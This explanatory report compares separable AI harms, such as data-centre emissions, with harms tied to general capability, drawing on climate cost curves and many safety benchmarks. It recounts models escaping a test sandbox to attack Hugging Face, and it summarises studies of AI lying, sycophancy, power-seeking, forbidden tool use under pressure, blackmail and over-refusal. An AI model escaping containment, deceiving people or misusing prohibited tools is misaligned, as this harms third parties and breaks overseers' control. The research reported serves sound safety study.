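# Which AI harms can be removed while keeping the service, and which are tied to general capability

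## What does it mean to remove a harm and keep the service?

Some harms from artificial intelligence (AI) systems are by-products, like smoke from a factory, and a developer can greatly reduce them while users keep nearly the same system. Others come from the abilities that make the system useful, so removing the danger also removes much of the usefulness. Environmental economists have long drawn a similar distinction between cleaning up an industry and shrinking it. The distinction matters for AI policy because a rule that works for a by-product may do nothing about a dangerous ability, or may remove the ability only by removing the product.

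A coal-fired power station is an easy case. Coal contains sulphur, which turns into sulphur dioxide in the furnace and later into acid rain. The operator can pass the flue gas through a spray of limestone and water, which reacts with the sulphur dioxide and removes most of it before the gas reaches the chimney. The equipment costs money and uses a little of the station's power, but customers get the same electricity as before.

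It is harder to remove the harm and keep the service when an AI model is good at finding flaws in software. A company's security team can run the model over the company's code to find weaknesses and repair them, but an intruder can run it over the same code to find the same weaknesses and break in. Both use the model in the same way and differ only in what they do with the results. A developer could make the model worse at finding flaws, but the security team would then find fewer of them too.

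Both harms are externalities, meaning costs that an activity puts on people who are not party to it and that its price leaves out. The villagers downwind may never have bought the station's electricity, and the customers whose records the intruder steals had no part in the intruder's use of the model. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses much the same definition but also counts benefits to outsiders. Whether a cost is external depends on who bears it, and we need a few more terms to describe what anyone would have to give up to stop it.

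Abatement means cutting a harmful by-product per unit of output, for example by fitting the limestone spray. Closing the station at weekends is not abatement, because it only reduces output. The service is what users want from the system, stated precisely enough to tell whether it has got worse, such as the number of megawatt-hours supplied or of genuine flaws found per thousand lines of code. A separable harm is one that can be cut a great deal while the service stays nearly the same. A capability-entangled risk comes from the same abilities that provide the service, so removing it removes much of the service. Knowledge or skill is dual use if it serves both beneficial and harmful ends, as flaw-finding does.

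Entanglement is a particular worry with AI because of general capability, the common factor behind a model's scores on many unrelated tests. Models that do better at mathematics also tend to do better at law questions and programming. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use the term more loosely, to mean accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and decision-making in typical environments. They add that a smarter model avoids more failures but can also do more damage or serve a malicious user better. Researchers can check whether a hazardous skill rises and falls with the common factor by comparing scores across many models. If it does, a developer will struggle to remove the skill without making the model worse at nearly everything.

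Chin similarly distinguishes hazards that arise when a model fails at something people want from those that arise when it succeeds at something they do not want. For biological weapons, Chin treats the model's capability itself as the hazard, since the same capability supports medical research. Chin does not tie environmental damage from AI to model capabilities at all.

### The cost of separation

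Few harms are perfectly separable or perfectly entangled, so it helps to have a quantity. The cost of separation is the share of the service lost for a given cut in the harm. Climate economics has a worked example of such a curve. DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, goes back to about 1990 and is the work of the economist William Nordhaus and several collaborators. It contains a function for the cost of cutting emissions:

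cost share = a × m^b

Here m is the share of emissions cut, from 0 to 1, and the cost share is the fraction of world output that the cut uses up. World output stands in for the service. The constant a is the cost share of ending emissions altogether (m = 1), and the exponent b determines how the cost share rises with m. With round values of a = 0.1 and b = 2.6, halving emissions costs 0.1 × 0.5^2.6, or about 1.6% of output, and ending them costs 10%.

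By contrast, if every cut to a harm reduces the service in proportion, the harm follows the same formula with a and b both equal to 1.

| Share of the harm cut | Output lost with a = 0.1, b = 2.6 | Service lost if every cut costs in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% | 10% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 50% |
| 90% | 7.6% | 90% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% |

The round values are close to those used in the 2023 version of DICE. In *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) set b at 2.6 and a at 0.109 for 2020. With those values, halving emissions in 2020 would have cost about 1.8% of output, and ending them about 11%. Barrage and Nordhaus then reduce a by 1.7% a year, so that by 2100 having no emissions would cost only 2.7% of output.

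DICE sets a using the price of a "backstop technology", a harmless zero-carbon source that can replace all fossil fuels. Barrage and Nordhaus put that price at $515 per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2050, in 2019 dollars, and choose a so that eliminating the last tonne costs exactly the backstop price. This gives a = pσ/b, where p is the backstop price and σ is the emissions per unit of output without controls. So a falls when the clean substitute gets cheaper or when the economy emits less per dollar of output to begin with. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that estimates of the price are controversial and that theirs is high compared with some others.

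The DICE curve assumes that a backstop exists, which is reasonable for energy because solar, wind and nuclear plants already work. Anyone applying the curve to AI has to say what the backstop would be, such as a system that finds flaws for defenders but is no use to attackers, or one that knows enough biology for a drug company but too little for a poisoner. Such a system may exist for some harms, but nobody has built one for others, and for those the curve may look more like the right-hand column of the table.

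The shape of the cost curve also matters more for catastrophes than for pollution. A power station that removes 90% of its sulphur has done most of what its neighbours could ask. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines", so that a 90% chance of success is one nine and 99.99% is four, and each further nine makes failure ten times less likely. They argue that no number of nines is enough to stop worrying about an existential risk, meaning one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential, because a single failure is final. With b at 2.6, the early cuts are nearly free and the late ones are expensive. Removing the last tenth of emissions costs 2.4% of output, more than removing the whole first half. This is much more reassuring for a harm that people can live with in small amounts than for one they can't.

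### The answer depends on how one describes the service

The more broadly a service is described, the more substitutes it has, and the less it costs to separate the harm from it. Burning coal produces carbon dioxide however the furnace is adjusted, so if the service is burning coal, the only option is to capture the gas afterwards, at considerable expense. If the service is supplying electricity, wind turbines can do it without producing the gas. If it is keeping a house warm, insulation can do part of the job without using electricity.

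Whether a harm can be removed while keeping the service depends on how the service is described, which leaves a lot of room for cheating. A company that wants to keep its product will describe the service as exactly what the product does, so that every restriction looks ruinous. A campaigner can describe it so broadly that almost any harm looks separable. No description is neutral, but one can fix the description before measuring anything, and choose one under which ordinary users would notice if part of the service were lost. If the flaw-finding model's service is to find flaws in any code that anyone supplies, shutting out the intruder removes part of the service, but if it is to find flaws in code that the user has a right to repair, the intruder can be shut out without any loss to the service, and the remaining problem is how to tell the two users apart.

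Whether a harm can be removed while keeping the service also depends on the available technology and on timing. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, describes two inventions of the chemist Thomas Midgley. Freon, used in refrigerators, led to the release of chlorofluorocarbons, which enlarged the hole in the ozone layer, and anti-knock petrol spread lead. Governments pushed industry towards hydrofluorocarbons and unleaded petrol, which cost more at the time but let people keep their refrigerators and cars. Regulation had already encouraged the research that made these substitutes workable. Other technologies proved harder to replace. Electric cars were on the road at the start of the twentieth century but lost to petrol cars, and a significant move back took most of a century. Light-water reactors became the usual design for nuclear power after the builders of nuclear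 submarines chose them. Heavy-water reactors were probably safer, but the alternatives fell behind for lack of development.

Gans, with AI in mind, models this point using two rival architectures for a general-purpose technology. The harm from each architecture grows with the number of industries that use it, and firms cannot filter the harm out, so reducing harm within one architecture means using it less. Society can escape the harm by switching to the other architecture, if that one turns out to be harmless and someone has kept developing it. Entanglement in an AI system may likewise result from today's methods of building models, so a risk found to be entangled in 2026 may or may not still be entangled in 2030.

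### Remove the source, restrict, or do less

People can do three things about a harm a system causes. They can remove its source, for example by training dangerous knowledge out of a model. They can restrict access or permissions. Or they can do less of the activity, by running the station for fewer hours or training fewer and weaker models.

Many AI safeguards are access restrictions, which leave an ability in the model but limit who may use it or for what. A developer might offer the flaw-finding model only to security firms that prove their identity. Training a model to refuse certain requests is also a form of restriction. It changes the model's propensity, which is what it tends to do, but leaves its abilities largely intact, so a user who gets around the refusals regains access to them. Operators can also restrict a deployed system's permissions, which are the tools, accounts, time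 and freedom from approval it has. For example, an operator can let a model read code but keep it off the internet, or require a person's approval before it runs anything.

Hendrycks and Mazeika borrow the formula Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability from industrial safety, where the multiplication sign only means that the factors interact. For a leak at a chemical plant, less dangerous chemicals reduce the hazard, a site far from town reduces exposure, and protective clothing reduces vulnerability. Among AI remedies, removing the source of a harm reduces the hazard, while restriction mainly reduces exposure. Measures that reduce vulnerability, such as repairing the world's software before anyone attacks it, may be excellent policy, but they don't change the system or its service.

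Hendrycks and Mazeika also list the principle of least privilege, under which an agent gets only the permissions and power that its task requires. Any permissions beyond these are separable almost by definition, because the operator can remove them and the agent can still do the task. Separation becomes difficult when the task itself needs broad permissions, as with running a company's computer network for a week without supervision.

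In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that involve breaking into deliberately flawed software, when the models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, hold OpenAI wholly responsible. They say the company had trained the models to be highly persistent, gave them ample resources, removed many safeguards and left them running for weeks with too little supervision. If that is right, tighter permissions could have prevented the attack without making the models any worse at security work. The models would still have been capable of breaking into real software.

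When a developer restricts a service to vetted security firms, those firms lose nothing and everybody else loses the whole service. A single figure for the loss caused by separating the harm from the service obscures this difference, because the average loss can be small even when a hobbyist, or a hospital in a poor country with nobody to fill in the forms, gets nothing.

Doing less is the bluntest remedy and sometimes the only one left. It may be affordable. Asked about slowing AI down and adding guardrails, the economist Justin Wolfers says that Americans should get more comfortable with losing their bet on the technology. In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, Wolfers (2026) estimates that the money invested so far equals only a year or two of growth in gross domestic product. But the cost of separating a harm from a service has to include the services that people would go without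 if AI stopped improving, which could be worth far more or far less than that investment.

### Climate change and AI as catastrophe problems

Comparisons between climate change and AI have become common. The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026) introduces both as human-caused and frightening. Writers who take the comparison further disagree about whether AI risk is another externality or a danger in the product itself.

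Gabriel Weil, a law professor who works on climate change as well as AI, calls the core policy problem of frontier AI a negative externality because developers create risks they do not bear, up to and including helping terrorists with a biological weapon. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* makes a similar argument, starting with a noisy bakery. A few neighbours can bargain with the baker or accept free bread, but a whole city breathing dirty air cannot settle the matter as easily. The essay then extends the argument to global pollution, climate change and AI.

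Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, gives the fullest version in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). In his framework, the chance of extinction rises with the stock of dangerous capability and falls with the stock of defensive capacity. Markets reward capability because its builders keep the profits, and neglect defence because its benefits spill over to rivals and to people not yet born. Survival is also a global public good, so each country has reason to let the others pay for it, as with the climate. But Leigh does not assume that the harmful uses can be filtered out. He observes that many areas of policy can separate productive from harmful activity, but that the line is often thinner in modern bioscience, where better modelling improves the design of both vaccines and pathogens.

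Others see the danger in building more powerful systems at all. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals, attributes extinction risk to "scaling", the building of ever larger, more autonomous and more opaque systems, and would confine frontier development to a secure international facility. After leaving Google in 2023, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said the remedy for climate change was obvious, "just stop burning carbon", but that it was not at all clear what to do about AI (Fortune, 2023). The climate remedy is easy to state because it removes a fuel and keeps the heating and transport, and nobody has an equally short description of what to remove from AI while keeping the rest.

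*Taking control* groups together opacity, autonomy and size, which may be separable. Users get nothing they want from opacity, so a less opaque system, if someone could build one, would be an improvement that took nothing useful away from them. Autonomy depends partly on permissions, which an operator can withhold. Size is the most closely tied to usefulness, so an argument that the product itself is the danger has to rest mostly on size.

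Weil defends the opposite view in *Your AI Breaks It?* by comparing AI with firearms. No one can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, Weil argues, whereas AI developers are working on safeguards against misuse. The argument is weaker than it looks because those safeguards are mostly restrictions, which leave the ability in place, and Weil concedes that engineers have known their guardrails were unlikely to hold. Weil also writes that no rules short of a global ban on models above some level of capability could ensure safety, which is close to saying that AI's good and bad uses are bound together.

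Much of the disagreement comes from answering different questions. Whether AI risk is an externality depends on who bears it, while whether it is entangled depends on what would be lost by removing it. It can be both, so calling it an externality does not imply that a filter could remove it with little loss. The parallel with climate is loose even on who bears the harm. Nearly all the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide falls on people other than the emitter, whereas a developer whose system killed everyone would die too, and a firm whose AI agent misbehaves is often the first to be harmed.

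Some writers reject the comparison, or its terms. Hattiangadi and colleagues consider the expectation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) baseless and the risk of an AI apocalypse minuscule. They argue that the real threat from the race to build AGI is its energy use, which they expect to reach 3% of global consumption by 2030, with fossil fuels meeting most of the extra demand. They may be right about energy, but the entangled risks would remain, because an AI system that is good at breaking into software can be dangerous without being AGI. *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a Cambridge book on world politics, objects to the word "externality" on the grounds that environmental costs were always internal to the way people live and that humans are entangled with the processes they try to control. This is a fair warning against expecting to remove any harm cleanly,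 but it does not help anyone decide which harms can be removed more cleanly than others.

### Harms that fit neither group

In *A human environmentalism*, the climate writer Bill McKibben (2026) groups together several reasons for alarm about AI: dirty and power-hungry data centres, lost jobs, and a real chance of mass death. To him, they look like good reasons to shut it down. The harm from a data centre's power supply might be removed while keeping the service, the chance of mass death may be tied to general capability, and job losses differ from both.

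Suppose a firm replaces its translators with a model that translates well. The translators lose their income because the service works as its buyers intended, not because of a leak, malfunction or misuse. There is no hazardous skill to lock away or give only to vetted users, though one could call this entanglement, since a model that translated badly would threaten fewer jobs. It is also not quite an externality like sulphur pollution, because the translators' loss is largely the firm's saving, and economists usually treat losses that come through prices and wages as a question of distribution. The natural remedies redistribute money rather than change the system. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, distinguish such economic risks from the capability risks that most safety research examines. They fear a repeat of the 40 years of stagnant wages in the first industrial revolution and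 propose a point-of-sale surcharge on the use of AI models. Further harms can follow, and Chin gives the example of political instability after mass unemployment.

McKibben's deepest worry, about what AI does to meaning and the sense of being human, is even harder to classify. A system could do that damage while running on clean electricity and helping no criminals. Concentrated power is hard to classify for a similar reason. Leigh warns that a government or company that controls machine intelligence far beyond the human level could gain so large an advantage that elections, competition and diplomacy no longer check it. The owner would be getting exactly the service it wanted, and restricting access to fewer users could make the problem worse.

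## How is the tie between a harm and general capability measured?

Researchers can test whether a harm is tied to general capability by ranking many models from weakest to strongest and checking whether the stronger ones show more of the harm. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic attempt, covering 26 chat models and 27 base models, which have learned to predict text but not to hold a conversation. Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B were among the strongest chat models tested. Much better models have since replaced both, so the figures describe models from early 2024.

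"Safetywashing" means presenting an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety. If a safety score rises whenever a developer trains a bigger model, the developer can report progress on safety without having worked on it. Calculating how scores change as models get bigger also identifies the harms that get worse.

### From test scores to a correlation

The calculation starts with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each of twelve capability tests, which cover areas such as school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. Ren and colleagues rescale every column to have mean 0 and variance 1, because otherwise the test with the most widely spread scores would have the most influence on the result.

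They then reduce the twelve columns to one by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differ most from one another. If B is the rescaled table and w is a list of twelve weights whose squares add up to 1, the method picks the w that gives Bw the largest variance. This w is the first principal component, and it gives each model a capability score:

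capability score of model i = B_i1 × w_1 + B_i2 × w_2 + … + B_i12 × w_12

An average model scores 0. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, Llama-3 8B scored 1.10, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

A single score can summarize twelve tests only if their results mostly agree. The first component accounted for 70.8% of the variance among chat models and 78.3% among base models. If the tests were uncorrelated, that share would be one twelfth, or about 8%. If every pair of tests had the same correlation r, it would be (1 + 11r)/12. The average pairwise correlation for chat models was 0.675, which gives 70%, so the result is close to what a single common factor would produce.

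A single capability score doesn't capture every difference between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model one such score and finds that it predicts benchmark results well. It also cites an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models are often strong at coding but weaker at vision and mathematics. A harm could therefore correlate strongly with coding skill but only weakly with general capability.

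The last step compares the capability scores with each safety score. Ren and colleagues first flip the safety scores where necessary, so that higher always means safer. They then compute Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models and so does not assume a straight-line relationship. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then without ties

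ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 5, 4, 3, 1, 2 on safety. The squared differences are 16, 4, 0, 9 and 9, which add up to 38, so ρ is 1 − 228/120, or −0.9. The most capable model is the least safe, and the safety ranking would be the exact reverse of the capability ranking if the two least capable models swapped safety ranks. Ren and colleagues would write this as −90%, while most other researchers use the decimal.

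For scale, they note that scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. They call anything below 40% low. They also correlate test scores with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, instead of the capability score. For most tests the two correlations are close.

### What the 2024 models showed

The table gives their results for chat models on the harms most relevant to this report. A minus sign means that more capable models were less safe.

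| What the test measures | Correlation of safety with capability |
|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge, biology | −87.5% |
| Hazardous knowledge, cybersecurity | −86.0% |
| Hazardous knowledge, chemistry | −81.1% |
| Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Ethical violations in text games | −53.0% |
| Harm to others in text games | −49.9% |
| Power-seeking in text games | −46.1% |
| Bias, ambiguous questions (BBQ) | −37.3% |
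| Bias, stereotyped sentences (CrowS-Pairs) | +28.5% |
| Bias, decisions about people (Discrim-Eval) | +33.2% |

The hazardous-knowledge scores come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on which a right answer counts against the model's safety. The correlations are about as strong as the one between the two college entrance exams, so a model's general ability nearly determined its rank on the hazard tests. A model that knows more science will also know more dangerous science. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example that evaluators may judge OpenAI's GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help with weapon design.

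Ren and colleagues conclude that the hazard tests are not prone to safetywashing, since a developer cannot improve the score just by building a stronger model. The harm itself grows as models get stronger, unless someone acts to reduce it.

Sycophancy, repeating back the answer a user seems to want, also got worse with capability. So did behaviour in MACHIAVELLI, a set of choose-your-own-adventure games in which a model can lie, grab power or hurt other characters. Yet scores on ETHICS, a test of whether models can recognise right and wrong in everyday situations, had a +82.2% correlation with capability. Stronger models knew more about morality but didn't behave better in the games, so testing what a model knows is a poor substitute for testing how it tends to behave.

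The three bias correlations are weak and point in different directions. With 26 models, a rank correlation has to be at least about 39% in either direction to pass the usual test for ruling out chance, and none of the three is that large. These tests don't clearly show that bias falls or rises as models become more capable.

### Correlation across models and intervention in one model

Before operators fitted limestone sprays to coal-fired power stations, the stations that supplied more electricity also emitted more sulphur dioxide. The correlation across stations would have been close to perfect, but it reflected how people built power stations at the time. Generating electricity didn't require emitting that much sulphur, and the sprays removed most of it.

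A correlation across AI models has the same limitation. It shows what happens as developers build more capable models using their usual methods, but not what happens when someone deliberately changes one model. Hazardous knowledge may correlate so strongly with capability only because developers train larger models on more of everything, including virology papers. If so, a developer might be able to leave out the dangerous papers and keep most of the model's usefulness. Filtering experiments test this.

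A weak correlation between bias and general capability means that scaling alone will not remove the bias, so someone has to work on it directly. It would be a mistake to conclude that this work will sacrifice little accuracy, because only debiasing experiments can measure the loss.

A correlation across models cannot show how much of the service an intervention removes, so the effect has to be measured on one model before and after the change. Suppose a developer filters the training data, and the model's score on a four-choice hazard test falls from 70% to 30%, where guessing would get 25%. The filter has removed 40 of the 45 points above guessing, or 89% of the hazardous knowledge that the test can detect. If the model's score on ordinary tasks falls from 80% to 78% at the same time, the filter has also removed 2.5% of the service.

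*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes both kinds of measurement for honesty. It first gives a model a reason to lie, such as a request to draft a misleading press statement, and then asks about the same fact neutrally to find what the model "believed". A statement that contradicts the neutral answers counts as a lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended by default to be more factually accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%).

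They then intervened in two small and already dated models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. Adding a single instruction to be honest and truthful raised their honesty scores by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points, respectively. Adjusting the models' internal representations towards honesty raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points. The models still lied often, but adding an instruction, which takes very little effort, slightly reduced a harm that had grown with scale.

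Correlations can also mislead because developers differ in more than the capability of their models. A rich company may build the strongest model and also spend the most on safety training, which would make capability itself appear to reduce harm. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer through long tasks, found that more capable models were generally safer, especially among proprietary models. It suggests safety tuning as one likely reason, alongside better reasoning and instruction-following. If that is right, a strong open-weight model without safety tuning may not be as safe.

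A training method can change a harm without changing its correlation with general capability, so correlations alone can miss the change. Calibration error measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy. In the 2024 data, it was 11.5% higher on average for chat models than for base models, but its correlation with accuracy was low for both groups.

### Newer models, and tests of what models choose to do

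Later studies have repeated parts of the 2024 exercise, with less clear results. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy in successive versions of Google's Gemini. Between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 62.1% to 91.9%, while resistance to sycophancy barely changed, from 1.43 to 1.42. In the generation between them, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model, but that gap later closed. Results from one company's models cannot overturn a correlation across many models, but they show that sycophancy does not have to keep getting worse as capability rises.

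*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest attempt to separate propensity from ability. The experimenters gave twelve models a task and two simulated tools, each supposedly able to complete it. They included a safe tool and a dangerous one, with instructions that prohibited using the dangerous tool and explained the consequences. The safe tool always returned an error, and the experimenters then sent up to twelve increasingly forceful messages about deadlines, lost revenue or the model's own replacement. Because the dangerous tool did the difficult work, even a model with no skill at hacking or biology could choose to misuse it.

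The models used the dangerous tool in an average of 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and 46.9% under pressure. The rate under pressure correlated only weakly with the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The Pearson correlation, which uses the values rather than their ranks, was about 0.10. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that a model's capability is largely unrelated to its propensity to use the dangerous tool.

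The correlation alone can't support that conclusion, because it covers only twelve models. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.10 across twelve models is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to +0.6. The spread between individual models is better evidence. OpenAI's o3 misused the tool in 10.5% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79.0%, although both were among the leading models of 2025. This gap suggests that training choices matter a great deal.

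The low rates were fragile, however. When the experimenters gave the dangerous tool a harmless-sounding name without changing its function or the warnings, the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. Good behaviour is a weak safeguard if it depends on a tool's name, even if it doesn't make the model less useful to the user.

*DecepEval* (2026) found that the link between capability and deception can change direction with the task. When testers gave models an incentive to deceive, stronger models generally deceived less in tool-use tasks but slightly more in coding. At similar levels of coding ability, Anthropic's Claude models deceived more than OpenAI's GPT models.

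There is also no general safety score to compare with general capability. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety tests. A single factor explained 47% of the variance between models, and three factors together explained 77%. The three were how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. A model can do well on one and badly on another, so researchers have to measure each harm's tie to capability separately.

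Their data also show that models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless requests that looked harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Refusal training, at least as developers have usually done it, seems to remove some of the service too.

### How the choice of test changes the answer

The same harm can look tied to general capability or separable from it, depending on how researchers score it. In half of BBQ, a bias test, the text does not contain enough information to answer the question, and a biased model answers with a stereotype. In the other half, the text contains the answer, so a model can do well through reading comprehension alone. Safety had a correlation with capability of −37.3% on the ambiguous half and +76.8% on the other. A company that reported only the second figure could claim that its stronger model was less biased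 when it had mainly improved at reading comprehension.

Calibration scores can mislead in a similar way, because the Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, is the sum of a calibration term and a term that depends on accuracy. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, and another is right 90% of the time and always states 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated. If we score only whether each answer was right, the first has a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the second looks better calibrated only because it is more accurate. In the 2024 data, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for chat models, compared with 20.1% for the calibration term alone.

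Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found the same problem in tests of AI agents. They audited four benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether each of 571 records of agents at work is unsafe. Safety scores had a correlation of +0.71 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, when measured by balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to catching unsafe records and clearing harmless ones. The correlation was +0.76 when safety was measured by F1, the benchmark's headline metric, but only +0.16 when it was measured by specificity, the share of harmless records that the model correctly cleared. The same answers could therefore support a claim that safety is closely tied to capability or that it is barely tied to it, depending on the metric.

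Another weakness of F1 is that a program can score well above zero without reading the records. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of unsafe records, p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). In R-Judge, p is 0.527, so the program's F1 is 0.690, which is higher than that of five of the 21 models with valid results.

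The measured correlation depended as much on the choice of models as on the metric. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between specificity and MMLU in the first nine models they tested, but it fell to 0.16 with twenty. They also compared capability with how well models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. The correlation was −0.44 across 21 models, which would suggest that more capable models do these things more often, but −0.16 across 40. The uncertainty is large enough that the two figures may not really differ.

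Among models from the same developer, the correlations varied in sign and averaged near zero. Models with similar knowledge scores also differed in safety between developers. This fits the view that training choices matter, but Wang and colleagues warn that "none of this is causal", and each developer contributed only a few models.

A test of hazardous knowledge may include ordinary science questions, such as how cells copy DNA, that any good biology student can answer. If most of the test consisted of such questions, it would correlate with general capability because it would itself be a capability test. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, checked this on twelve commercial models, using a bank of 3,773 chemistry and biology questions, of which only 304 were specific to hazards.

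Eleven of the twelve models scored lower on those 304 questions alone, by as much as 7.3 percentage points, and the average drop was 3.8. General science skill had made them look more dangerous than they were. But the models stayed in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between the two sets of scores. The inflated scores could therefore mislead a regulator deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, but they have much less effect on a correlation like those of 2024, which depends only on the order. The check is weaker for biology, since 265 of the 304 questions were about chemistry.

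Jin and colleagues also measured how well each model resisted a user who repeatedly pressed for dangerous help over five rounds. Hazardous knowledge rose within every family of models over 41 months of releases. Resistance did not track that knowledge, and models with similar knowledge had widely different resistance scores. On a scale of 0 to 100, the scores ranged from 60.2 for DeepSeek-V3 to 99.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8. Developers can evidently make a knowledgeable model much harder to misuse, but they do so by restricting it rather than removing the knowledge.

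For any harm, we need to know whether it rises with capability when developers build stronger models in the usual way, and whether an intervention can break that link while leaving users with most of the service.

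## Can AI's emissions be cut without cutting its use?

Carbon dioxide is the closest thing AI has to the power station's sulphur. The servers that train and run models sit in data centres, which draw most of their power from the grid, and a model gives the same answer whether its electricity came from coal or from wind. Three quantities determine the emissions from running it:

emissions = amount of use × electricity per use × carbon per unit of electricity

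Suppose people ask a chatbot a billion questions a day, each answer takes 0.3 watt-hours, and the grid emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. The answers take 300,000 kilowatt-hours a day and cause 120 tonnes of emissions. Halving the number of questions, the electricity per answer or the carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour would halve the emissions, and only the last two would do so without reducing use. Better chips, software and cooling reduce the electricity per answer, and cleaner power stations reduce the carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour.

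A developer can also save electricity by using a smaller model, but users then get worse answers. Cleaner power cuts emissions without making the answers worse.

### A worked example from 403 data centres

Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, studied 403 of the largest data centres in the United States over the year to April 2025. The journal *Nature Sustainability* published the final version in November 2026. No public list of these sites exists, so the team, based mainly at Harvard, compiled one and checked it against satellite images. The average site could draw 39.9 megawatts, and in the central scenario it drew 58% of that over the year:

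403 × 39.9 megawatts × 8,760 hours × 0.58 ≈ 82 terawatt-hours (TWh)

Eighty-two terawatt-hours (TWh), or 82 billion kilowatt-hours, is about 1.8% of American electricity use. The total ranges from 68 TWh at a 48% load to 99 TWh at a 70% load.

To calculate carbon emissions from electricity use, the team assumed that each data centre uses the average mix of its regional grid, so a plant that generates 10% of a region's electricity supplies 10% of the data centre's. *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* (Dominici, 2026) gives the published result as 25.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year (range 21 to 31 million), roughly what Denmark emits.

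Emissions of 25.7 million tonnes from 82 TWh of electricity work out to about 313 grams per kilowatt-hour. At 50 grams, roughly the level of France's largely nuclear grid, the same electricity would emit 4.1 million tonnes, or 84% less, without changing how any model runs.

Guidi and colleagues' June 2026 preprint had a much higher carbon figure than the published version, about 45 million tonnes for the same 82 TWh, or 545 grams per kilowatt-hour. The published figure fits the fuel mix better. Gas supplied about 38% of the electricity and coal 15%, which works out to just over 300 grams per kilowatt-hour at typical rates of 400 grams for gas and 1,000 for coal. Even with the preprint's figure, switching to electricity that emits 50 grams per kilowatt-hour would cut emissions by 91%, so the case for calling the harm separable doesn't depend on which figure is right.

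Cutting AI's emissions without cutting its use depends on where the clean electricity comes from. According to Dominici, a kilowatt-hour in Wyoming carried more than twice the carbon of one in Oregon. But many of Oregon's dams have been running for decades. If a new data centre takes their output, other customers may use gas power instead, and total emissions would fall little. Grid averages divide existing emissions among users, so they can't be used to predict what happens when one user moves. The 84% cut will happen only if someone builds new clean supply to match the demand.

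Cutting AI's emissions without cutting its use would require building a lot of clean power. *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers* (Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI servers across the United States could add 24 to 44 million tonnes of emissions a year. Even with best practice in siting and efficiency, offsetting the remaining emissions might take 28 gigawatts of wind or 43 gigawatts of solar power, according to Oxford's Environmental Change Institute. For comparison, Meta alone has signed contracts for more than 30 gigawatts of clean energy (Harder, 2026, *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%*).

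The extra cost of clean electricity would be modest by the industry's standards. If clean, reliable electricity cost $50 more per megawatt-hour than the present mix, a deliberately high guess, the extra bill for 82 TWh would be $4.1 billion a year. That is about 1% of the capital investment made by five technology companies in 2025, which the International Energy Agency (IEA) puts at more than $400 billion.

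### Electricity is harder to cut than carbon

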